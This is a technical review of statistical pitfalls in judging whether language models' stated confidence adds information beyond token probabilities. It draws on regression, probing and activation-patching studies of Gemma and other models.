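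$$\eta^2_p = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

where each $SS$ is a sum of squares, the amount of variation due to the factor or left unexplained. Suppose withdrawing the answer accounts for 30 units of variation in stated confidence, correctness for 5, and 70 remain unexplained. The values are then 30/100 = 0.30 and 5/75 = 0.07. They have different denominators, so they don't add up to a share of the total. They also describe what the signal varies with, which is no measure of how well it would find errors.

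### Fits with thousands of features

In Gemma 3 27B, the activations at one position are 5,376 numbers, while the baseline may be a single score. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had ratings for 3,000 trivia questions. With more features than answers, an ordinary regression can fit any outcome exactly, even random numbers, so its $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to is meaningless.

They dealt with this in two ways. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, choosing the weights $w$ that minimize

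$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j w_j^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of answer $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers fit the weights on four fifths of the answers, predict the remaining fifth, and rotate until every answer has a prediction from a model that never saw it. They compute $R^2$ from these predictions for activations alone, token-probability scores alone and both together, and define

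$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}})$$

The difference can be negative because useless features worsen predictions on new answers. Replacing negative values with zero pushes the average of many near-zero results slightly above zero. Reporting the raw difference with an interval avoids this.

Using the same penalty strength, $\alpha = 1$, for every fit causes a subtler problem. The joint fit combines a few token-probability scores with thousands of activations that can already reproduce the training data, so the scores may get too little weight. If so, the joint $R^2$ is too low, which makes both unique parts too small and the shared part too large. This would make a positive result for activations more convincing. But reporting the best of many layers makes the result slightly too high, because the best score is partly luck.

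Researchers can give each group of features its own penalty and choose both the penalties and the layer using only the training answers. A simpler option is to first compress the activations into one number per answer. Researchers train a probe on the activations and add its prediction for each held-out answer to the baseline in a small regression.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address a different mistake, which is to train separate probes on the new representation and on the baseline and subtract one score from the other. Suppose the baseline has an $R^2$ of 0.30, the activations 0.20 and the two together 0.45. The subtraction gives −0.10, which suggests that activations are worthless, although adding them to the baseline raises the score by 0.15. Conditional probing gives the probe both inputs:

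$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

$B$ is the baseline, $\phi$ the activations, and $\mathbf{0}$ a row of zeros that keeps the input the same length. For the two upper layers of ELMo, an early language model, simple subtraction gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between layers was therefore of information already in the input words.

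Hewitt and colleagues also define what such a probe measures. In the classical theory of information, activations add nothing to the text of the question and answer, because the text and the model's fixed weights fully determine them. By the same standard, an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the plain version, even to a reader without the key. Their alternative counts only what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can use:

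$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured by log-probability, that any probe in the family can reach. With linear probes, conditional probing answers how much the activations make linearly available that the baseline does not. A more flexible family could give a different answer.

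### The choice of outcome

Each of these methods needs an outcome to predict, and explaining variance in stated confidence is different from predicting correctness better. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used stated confidence as the outcome for their variance partitioning. Token-probability scores explained 10% of the variance, and activations explained a further 38%. These figures describe what goes into the model's stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

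If a model's stated confidence partly follows answer length, activations that encode length can explain some of the variation in that confidence without helping to detect errors. Activations might also reveal errors that don't affect the model's stated confidence.

Activations also have an advantage over token probabilities when the outcome is stated confidence, because the model computes its rating from its activations. The study collected two ratings of each answer, using different prompt layouts, and the ratings correlated at only 0.63, so some of the variation in a rating is specific to the layout. Activations recorded in the same run as the rating may also predict this layout-specific variation, but token probabilities from an earlier run cannot. Averaging ratings over several layouts before fitting would remove much of this advantage.

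### Imperfect controls

The most serious failure occurs when the baseline is an imperfect measure of what it stands for. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished after controlling for the recorded temperature. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt. These ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature. Sales and deaths still had a correlation of 0.33. This false finding appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

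The same thing can happen with confidence signals. Suppose a single hidden cause, such as how well the model has learned a fact, lies behind the baseline, the new signal and the outcome. It correlates with them at 0.84, 0.60 and 0.60, and they have no other connection. Each pair then correlates at the product of its two values:

- baseline and new signal: 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.504
- baseline and outcome: 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.504
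- new signal and outcome: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The partial correlation between the new signal and the outcome, controlling for the baseline, is

$$\frac{0.36 - 0.504 \times 0.504}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.504^2)(1 - 0.504^2)}} = \frac{0.106}{0.746} \approx 0.14$$

The new signal contains no information of its own, and it measures the hidden cause much less accurately than the baseline does. It still keeps a correlation of 0.14 because it captures some of the part of the cause that the baseline misses.

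More data makes these false positives more likely. With 100 answers, a partial correlation of 0.14 would usually be dismissed as noise, but with 3,000 it is about eight standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni's false-positive rates also rise with sample size, reaching 76% for 30,000 cases when the true correlations were 0.2 and the reliability was 0.4. The rates are usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measures detect no effects, real or spurious, and very accurate ones properly control for what they measure.

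A related mistake is to conclude that two signals measure different things because each still predicts the outcome after controlling for the other. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8. If the quantity correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, both measures are separate, significant predictors in more than 65% of samples of size 300. Stated confidence and token probability could likewise both be significant predictors while measuring the same underlying belief.

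The best remedy is a better baseline, which for agreement between samples partly means taking more samples. If the true share of samples that give a particular answer averages 0.7 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of the observed share is about 0.88 with ten samples and 0.97 with forty. Repetition does not remove the dependence of sequence likelihood on wording, so it helps to include several different baselines in the same regression.

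Researchers can also account for measurement error in the analysis itself. Structural equation models treat the hidden cause as an unobserved variable and estimate it from several measures. If there is only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and repeating the analysis for each. A result that holds only when the baseline is assumed to be almost perfectly reliable deserves little trust. In the example above, the partial correlation is 0.14 if the baseline is assumed to be perfectly reliable, 0.09 if its reliability is 0.85, zero at the true value of 0.71, and −0.11 at 0.60.

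Kumaran argues that the token-probability control only needs to capture most of the correctness-related variance it shares with stated confidence. That may not be enough, since the baseline in the example captures 71% of the hidden cause and still leaves a false link. But that link is positive, so this kind of error would not explain a residual that is unrelated or negatively related to correctness.

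### Curved relations and flipped signs

Most of these analyses control for the baseline by fitting a straight line between it and accuracy. Suppose a model's token probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, equally often, and its accuracy at those levels is 20%, 80% and 90%. The best straight line predicts 28%, 63% and 98%. If the model states confidences of exactly 20%, 80% and 90% at those levels, the stated confidence corrects the line's errors and seems to add information. But anyone who knew the token probability could have worked out the stated confidence, so it only supplies the correct curve between token probability and accuracy.

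The remedy is to model the baseline's effect as a flexible curve, or to split the answers into narrow bands of token probability and compare them within each band. Switching from probabilities to log probabilities is also a useful check. It leaves the AUROC of token probability unchanged but can change the residual of any signal fitted to it.

Suppression is a different trap, in which a signal that is positively related to the outcome gets a negative weight once the baseline is in the regression. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the weight of the second of two standardized predictors as

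$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_{Y2} - r_{Y1}\, r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_{Y1}$ and $r_{Y2}$ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. When all three are positive, the sign of the weaker predictor flips if $r_{12}$ is greater than $r_{Y2}/r_{Y1}$. In one of their examples, the correlations are 0.44, 0.10 and 0.60. Since 0.60 is greater than 0.10/0.44, or 0.23, the weights are 0.59 and −0.26.

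Suppose we predict correctness from token probability and then add stated confidence. Stated confidence is slightly higher for right answers overall, but among answers with the same token probability, those with higher stated confidence are more often wrong. The unique $R^2$ of stated confidence doesn't show this reversal because it can't be negative in an ordinary regression. If stated confidence explains 0.01 of the variance on its own and 0.04 uniquely, it seems more useful once token probability is included, and the shared part is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03.

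Researchers should therefore report the sign of the weight along with the unique part. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* (2017) treats negative shared parts as a warning of suppression. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* (2026) notes that the signs of shared parts can be hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated, and focuses on the unique parts.

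### Ties and coarse scores

Models tend to use only a few confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used eight different values and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. One of Kumaran's models gave a confidence of 100 to over 98% of its answers on one question set. Such a score can hardly rank answers, though the model may have much more information than it reports. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and gives a score below 100 to only 20 answers, all of them wrong, the AUROC is 0.52.

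Ties also distort residuals. In the invented example below, stated confidence is a coarse version of token probability. It is 0.95 when the token probability is at least 0.5, and 0.15 otherwise.

| Token probability | Stated confidence | Correct | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | No | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | No | +0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | No | +0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | Yes | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | Yes | −0.04 |
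| 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes | −0.15 |

The raw stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.67. The residual's AUROC is only 0.33 because of the subtraction, not because the unexplained part of the model's confidence is misleading. Among the five answers with the same stated confidence, subtracting a line that rises with token probability gives the highest residual to the answer with the lowest token probability. This reverses the order of the token probabilities, which ranked these answers correctly.

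A residual AUROC below 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model is more confident in its wrong answers, unless the researchers have ruled out this effect. This matters for Kumaran's study, which used ten confidence phrases and found several such values. Fitting a flexible curve solves the problem in the example, because a step at 0.5 predicts stated confidence perfectly and leaves no residual.

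Another remedy is to get finer scores from the same reports. Merdjanovska and colleagues weight each possible digit by the probability the model gave it:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P_{\text{tens}}(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P_{\text{units}}(d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95", but its tens digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and its units digit was 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a score of 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. This treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. On the film reviews, the method raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630. Across four data sets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the benefit was in the choice of thresholds. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user would have to discard 39.7% of the labels with the original scores, but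 28.1% with the weighted scores. The same method works for confidence phrases if each starts with a different token, but it always requires access to token probabilities.

When scores are coarse, the way a curve is drawn can change which method appears to be best. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of labels a user discards, starting with the least confident, and compared the area under the curve for five methods. Agreement among four samples came first (0.808) when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds, but last (0.683) when they used steps, which they recommend. Straight lines give a method credit for thresholds that its tied scores do not offer. Token probabilities had almost no ties and scored 0.723 both ways.

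### Controls that depend on the outcome

A control that is a consequence of the outcome can remove a real effect or create a false one, so adding controls does not always make a test stricter. Kumaran measures how hard a question is by the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered it correctly, and reasonably uses this as a control when predicting whether a model will withdraw its answer. If the same measure were used as a control when predicting GPT-4o's own correctness, it would be nearly a copy of the outcome, and hardly any other signal could improve the prediction.

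Restricting the analysis to certain answers can cause a similar error. Suppose token probability and stated confidence are each high half the time, independently of each other, and a model keeps its answer if at least one of them is high. Among the answers it keeps, stated confidence is high for half of those with high token probability and all of those with low token probability. The two signals now look negatively related, although they were independent before the selection.

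Researchers cannot tell from the data which controls are safe. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) points out that the same correlations can arise whether a third variable causes the predictor or results from it, and that the statistical test is the same in both cases. Researchers have to decide from the order of events, and control only for things that were settled before the outcome and do not depend on it. Difficulty ratings from people or other models meet this condition.

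### When the increment is zero

A study may find that a signal adds nothing because its test was too weak to detect a benefit. Suppose the estimated change in AUROC is zero. If the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.01, any benefit for ranking answers is small, but an interval from −0.05 to +0.05 is too wide to rule out a meaningful benefit. Researchers should decide in advance how large an increment would matter and check that their sample could detect it. A more flexible probe might also succeed where a linear probe finds nothing, and stated confidence may appear to add nothing only because the model used few distinct values.

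Stated confidence may still be useful to someone who can't see token probabilities, even if a convincing null result shows that it adds nothing to them. Such a result also doesn't prove that the model never evaluates its answers. If an evaluation influenced both the model's stated confidence and its choice of answer, the token probabilities would already reflect it, and the regression would count its effect in the shared part.

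## How much of stated confidence token probabilities explain

In Google's Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities explain about a tenth of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations just after the answer explain far more. It is less certain that these activations reflect a judgment of the answer, because the main experiments don't rule out several simpler explanations.

### Early comparisons

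Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022, using models of up to 52 billion parameters that judged their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration. The models also judged short answers better when the prompt listed five of their own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The list shows how much the samples agree, so some of the gain may come from that agreement rather than from better evaluation of the answer itself.

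In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* reported that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 with stated confidence and 0.140 with agreement among ten samples, while GPT-4 had 0.024 and 0.078. These results don't compare stated confidence with token probabilities, which many companies did not release. Better calibration also didn't guarantee a better ranking of answers. With Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence cut the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 but was less useful for deciding which answers to discard.

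Later studies disagree about which signal is better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested smaller open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of ten-option questions, and found that stated confidence had the higher ECE in every main model, by 0.29 to 0.58. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

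Calibration scores can't show how much stated confidence and token probability overlap, because two equally well calibrated signals can still disagree about individual answers. Correlations can show this overlap, and they tend to be low. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found weak or negative rank correlations between the two signals in most of its multiple-choice tests, although their averages were close. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little to no correlation in machine translation. One signal can also rise without the other for the same answer. In one conversational test of Qwen 2.5 7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that likelihood rose but stated confidence did not for 172 of 200 trivia questions. It found a drop in stated confidence in this model but not in other model families.

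### Gemma's ratings and its token probabilities

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues measured the share of variance in stated confidence that token probabilities explain. Gemma answered TriviaQA questions and then, in a separate run, was given each question with its answer and chose one of ten confidence phrases without giving reasoning. It answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens.

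The researchers then predicted stated confidence from six summaries of those log-probabilities, using regressions tested on held-out answers.

| Summary of the answer's token log-probabilities | Variance in stated confidence explained |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.1% |
| Mean | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance across tokens | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
| Highest | 2.5% |
| All six together | 10.0% |

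The individual figures for the six measures add up to 37%, but together the measures explain no more than the lowest log-probability does alone. They evidently contain much the same information, at least for answers of only a few tokens.

Random variation in the ratings does not account for the low total. Gemma rated each answer twice, first in the run that produced it, and the two ratings correlated at 0.63. One rating therefore explains 40% of the variance in the other, four times as much as all six summaries together. If both ratings measure one stable opinion equally well, that opinion accounts for 63% of the variance in each, and token probabilities explain at most about a sixth of that 63%. They explained even less of the variance in the first ratings, where the mean log-probability accounted for only 4.9%.

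The researchers recorded activations at the post-answer position, the line break straight after the answer. Adding these activations to the six summaries raised the explained variance in stated confidence by 38 percentage points, to about 48%, at layer 40, the best layer.

The paper's plots show different values for what looks like the same quantity. The plot in the main text controls only for the mean log-probability, while the 38 points come from an analysis that controls for all six summaries. In a third plot, the activations alone explain up to about 75%. That is well above the 48% for activations and summaries combined, which should be impossible if the fits were otherwise equal.

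The likely cause is the ridge penalty. The researchers used a fixed penalty of 1 for the 38-point analysis, but chose the penalty for the third plot by how well it worked at another position. With more activations than answers, a weak penalty lets the regression fit noise. The 38 points therefore probably underestimate what a linear probe can add. In both analyses, the activations predict the rating much better than token probabilities do.

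### Tracing the rating back to the answer

Activations can predict a model's confidence ratings well even if the model doesn't use them to produce those ratings. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues therefore changed activations inside Gemma and observed the effect on its ratings, to test whether the model computes its confidence only when asked or earlier. In their prompt, the request for a rating comes after the answer and the line break, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If those activations control the rating, the model must have computed something relevant before the request appeared.

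Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. The researchers calculated this direction as the difference in average activations between 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance". Adding the direction at the post-answer position raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at that position, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon that ends the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

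Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a confidence rating. The researchers replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other answers, which lowered Gemma's rating to the lowest confidence phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single position. At layer 25, restoring the post-answer position recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Replacing only the post-answer activations with an average, with the answer left intact, partly disrupted the ratings.

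In the swapping test, the researchers moved post-answer activations from one question to another. A high-confidence answer got a lower rating when it received activations from a low-confidence answer, and the reverse also held. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any swap causes. The two questions in each swap were about the same length, as were their answers, so length does not explain the shift.

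The researchers traced the route the information takes by blocking attention between positions in a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. When it could not attend to the post-answer position, about 21% changed. Blocking attention from the post-answer position to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. This order of layers suggests that the post-answer position collects information from the answer and the final colon retrieves it later.

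The route is less clear in the main prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating. Blocking the direct link from the final colon to the post-answer position had no effect there. Hiding the whole answer from all later tokens changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the post-answer position had access to it. Other tokens must therefore pass on information about the answer, including some that come after the request for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant route but not the only one.

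They also conclude that the model computes its confidence while it generates the answer, but their activations come from a run in which Gemma reread an answer it had already written. The two cases are identical only if the preceding text is identical, and here it differed because the prompt for the original answers began with the confidence instructions. The tests show that Gemma forms a usable signal before it is asked for its confidence when it rereads an answer, but they do not directly show that it does so when it first writes an answer without any prior mention of confidence.

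The causal results mostly held with another rating scale and in other models. Gemma gave similar results with a 0 to 100 scale, and so did Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering affected Qwen less. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before answering, also responded to patching and swapping. Replacing its post-answer activations with an average had no effect, perhaps because the reasoning text contained the same information. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which leaves little variation to study. Such uniform ratings may be common in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

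### The position that produces the answer

Gemma computes the probabilities of the answer's first token at the colon before the answer. Steering the activations there or replacing them with an average did not change Gemma's confidence ratings, and patching them did not restore the ratings. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues take this as evidence that stated confidence comes from an evaluation of the answer rather than from the signals that produced the answer.

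That inference is weak. In these tests the answer was already in the prompt, so changing activations at the colon could not change it. Because the colon comes before the answer, its activations can represent the model's prediction of the answer but not how probable the written answer turned out to be. A later position would have to combine that prediction with the written answer, even if the rating were only a readout of token probability. The null result rules out a rating copied from a signal stored at the colon, which is only one form a first-order account could take.

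Activations at this colon explain about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, roughly twice as much as the six log-probability summaries. This complicates the paper's account, because this part of the variance cannot come from evaluating an answer the model has not yet written. It could reflect how difficult or unfamiliar the question is, or how strongly the model leans towards an answer.

The pattern is different for multiple-choice questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from the same research group, found that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding these activations to the option probabilities raised the explained variance by 27 percentage points. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost nothing. Because the options are in the prompt,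 the model can compare them before it answers. Where the signal appears therefore seems to depend on when the possible answers first become available to the model.

### Is the rest a judgment of the answer?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues say that their results suggest "a richer evaluation of question-answer fit". The results show that stated confidence is more than a linear function of six log-probability summaries. But because of the study's design, more evidence is needed to show that it reflects an evaluation of fit.

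Activations had an advantage over token probabilities because they came from the same run as the rating. If a stable opinion accounts for only 63% of the variance in a rating, activations that explain 75% must also capture something specific to that run. A fairer test would use activations from one run to predict the rating in another.

The six summaries also leave out much of what a first-order signal can contain. They describe only the tokens Gemma wrote, not the alternatives, so they omit token entropy, semantic entropy and agreement between samples. They also omit the frequency of the names in the answer and the difficulty of the question. If Gemma's ratings followed the total probability of a meaning over all its wordings, the summaries would miss part of that probability, as in Kuhn and colleagues' Paris example.

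Experiments on another model suggest that the omission could matter. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was regularly overconfident when it stated its confidence straight after answering, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable. They suggest that both sampling and long reasoning let the model explore the answers it might give. A set of samples can thus contain information that is missing from both a single answer's token probabilities and a quick rating.

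The causal tests show that the post-answer activations control the rating, but not what those activations measure. Suppose Gemma gave low ratings whenever a question concerned an obscure person, whether or not the answer fitted. The activations would then encode obscurity, and steering along the direction that encodes it would change the ratings. Transplanting activations from a question about an obscure person would lower the rating of another answer. These results would look just like the paper's.

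A later study by an overlapping team gives better evidence that the answer itself affects stated confidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 questions. Gemma's average stated confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers, 0.12 for clearly wrong answers on the same topic and 0.06 for answers from an unrelated field. The questions were the same for all three types of answer, so difficulty cannot explain the differences. But Gemma would presumably also give an unrelated answer a much lower sequence likelihood than a plausible one, so confidence based on fluency would fall in the same order. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal likelihood would separate the two explanations.

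Results from smaller models give less support to the idea that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) replaced wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with the true answers before asking for a confidence rating. A model that was good at judging whether an answer fits the question would usually become more confident. In some cases the models did, but in others their preference for high ratings barely changed or fell sharply. In a control test, a plausible wrong answer shifted stated confidence in much the same way as the true one. The ratings evidently responded to a change of answer but did not reliably reflect whether the change was an improvement. Gemma 3 27B is nine times larger and may well be better at this, but showing it would require the same replacement test.

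### The model's verdict on its own answer

If stated confidence reflects an evaluation, it should predict whether the model will reject its own answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma answered each question and stated its confidence. They then showed Gemma its answer again, and it marked the answer correct or incorrect with a single "Y" or "N". Finally, it gave a second answer.

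Gemma's verdicts helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. It rejected 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers but only about 2% of its correct ones, so about five in six rejections were justified. It still accepted most of its wrong answers. Giving a second answer raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Mean log-probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence scored 0.737 and log-probability 0.481, which is no better than chance. (An appendix table gives these values as 0.703 and 0.530.) Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues conclude that these results rule out a first-order account of Gemma's confidence.

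However, these comparisons test predictions of the model's verdict, not of whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence and the verdict are replies to almost the same question, so one should predict the other even if both are poor guides to correctness. Suppose a model states high confidence in any answer that contains a famous name, and then accepts it. Its confidence would help predict its verdicts even if such answers were no more likely than others to be correct.

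The same limit applies even more strongly to the comparison among wrong answers, where no signal can separate right from wrong because every answer is wrong. An AUROC of 0.737 means that Gemma had usually stated lower confidence in the errors it later rejected than in those it accepted. When the researchers used correctness as the outcome, stated confidence lost its advantage over log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76.

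Stated confidence's advantage in predicting verdicts also varies between models and tasks. In Qwen 2.5 7B, log-probability predicted the verdict better than stated confidence (0.750 versus 0.703), and the two together reached 0.812. On MNLI, where the model must say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, stated confidence scored only 0.567 among Gemma's wrong "neutral" answers. Among the "neutral" answers that Gemma accepted, its average confidence was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

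On TriviaQA, a probe on post-answer activations predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for log-probability, stated confidence and actual correctness combined. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.21 with log-probability. As before, the activations came from the run that produced the verdict, but they were recorded before the model saw the request for one.

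Patching confirmed that these activations can influence the verdict. Replacing the answer tokens with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its correct answers from its errors, and restoring the post-answer activations at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the post-answer signal alone had no effect. Removing both that signal and the one at the last answer token did more damage than removing only the last-token signal, so the two positions appear to hold overlapping information.

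### Which errors the model can correct

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues also tested whether any signal predicts that a second attempt will succeed. After a wrong first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 856 cases, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together predicted which new answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.475, compared with 0.614 for the probe of post-answer activations.

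This outcome is a fact about the world rather than another of the model's judgments, so it is a better test of whether the activations contain useful knowledge. But the effect is small. Qwen showed a similar gap, 0.679 to 0.575. Scores were much higher on MNLI (0.862) and for the wrong answers written by GPT-4o (0.81 to 0.86). But in the GPT-4o test, Gemma had often answered the question correctly before it saw the wrong answer, so a probe could do well just by recognising questions that are easy for Gemma.

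The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by measuring what Gemma knows as the share of 20 sampled answers to each question that were correct. Adding the probe to a baseline that included this measure still raised the AUROC for a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934. The high baseline shows that this test covered much easier cases than the 856 revised errors, where the other signals were at chance.

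The paper also reports that the probe for the verdict and a probe for the share of correct samples use almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.007. Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would typically be about as close to perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.01 in magnitude. Perpendicular weights also do not guarantee unrelated predictions, because the activations they are applied to are correlated with one another.

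The share of correct samples also differs from agreement between samples. Suppose Gemma gives the same wrong answer in 18 of 20 samples for one question and 20 different wrong answers for another. The share of correct samples could be zero for both questions, but agreement with the wrong answer would be 0.9 for the first and at most 0.05 for the second. The control therefore doesn't distinguish a consistently repeated error from a guess, and Gemma may well reject guesses more readily.

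## Whether the unexplained part of stated confidence tracks correctness

Gemma's stated confidence predicted its later verdict on an answer better than token probabilities did, but it did not predict correctness any better. In a June 2026 study, Kumaran looks for this pattern in seven models, one of them in two modes. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. His results are good evidence that stated confidence adds little information about correctness when models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning. They are weaker evidence about what the unexplained part of stated confidence is.

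### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

The design comes from experiments in which a rodent chooses left or right by smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In those experiments, the waiting is the measure of confidence. Kumaran measures confidence separately from the later decision, so he can compare what each one tracks.

A model first answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. The first two requests don't mention withdrawing an answer. In a third request, the model sees the same material and chooses between showing the answer to a fictitious user and withdrawing it, which counts as "I don't know". The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option. A neutral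 version omits the warning.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered questions from SimpleQA and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, all without reasoning. SimpleQA contains hard factual questions, which Kumaran turned into four-option multiple choice, and the MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. All four models withdrew wrong answers more often than correct ones on both sets, although the difference was sometimes small. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withdrew 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its correct ones, while Gemma 4 withdrew 17% and 14%.

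The rival signal is the calibrated option probability. The model gives each option a raw score $\ell_j$, and the probability of the chosen option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Kumaran chooses the constant $T$, called the temperature, to give the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. It ranged from 3.4 to 7.8 for these four models, so their raw probabilities were far too extreme. If the four scores are 10, 6, 6 and 6, the chosen option has a probability of 0.95 with $T = 1$ but 0.48 with $T = 4$.

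This step can change the option probability's AUROC when there are more than two options, although *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which uses the same signal, treats the AUROC as unaffected. If a second question has scores of 10, 8, −10 and −10, its top option has a probability of 0.88 with $T = 1$ and 0.62 with $T = 4$. The first question ranks above it before calibration and below it afterwards. Unlike stated confidence, the option probability therefore gets a little help from an answer key.

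### Two outcomes for one signal

For each signal, Kumaran subtracts its AUROC for correctness from its AUROC for withdrawal. A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's decision to withdraw better than it predicts correctness.

| Questions and model | Answers withdrawn | Gap, confidence phrases | Gap, confidence numbers | Gap, option probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 68% | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
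| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 15% | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 72% | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 9% | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 83% | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 6% | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 73% | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 31% | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

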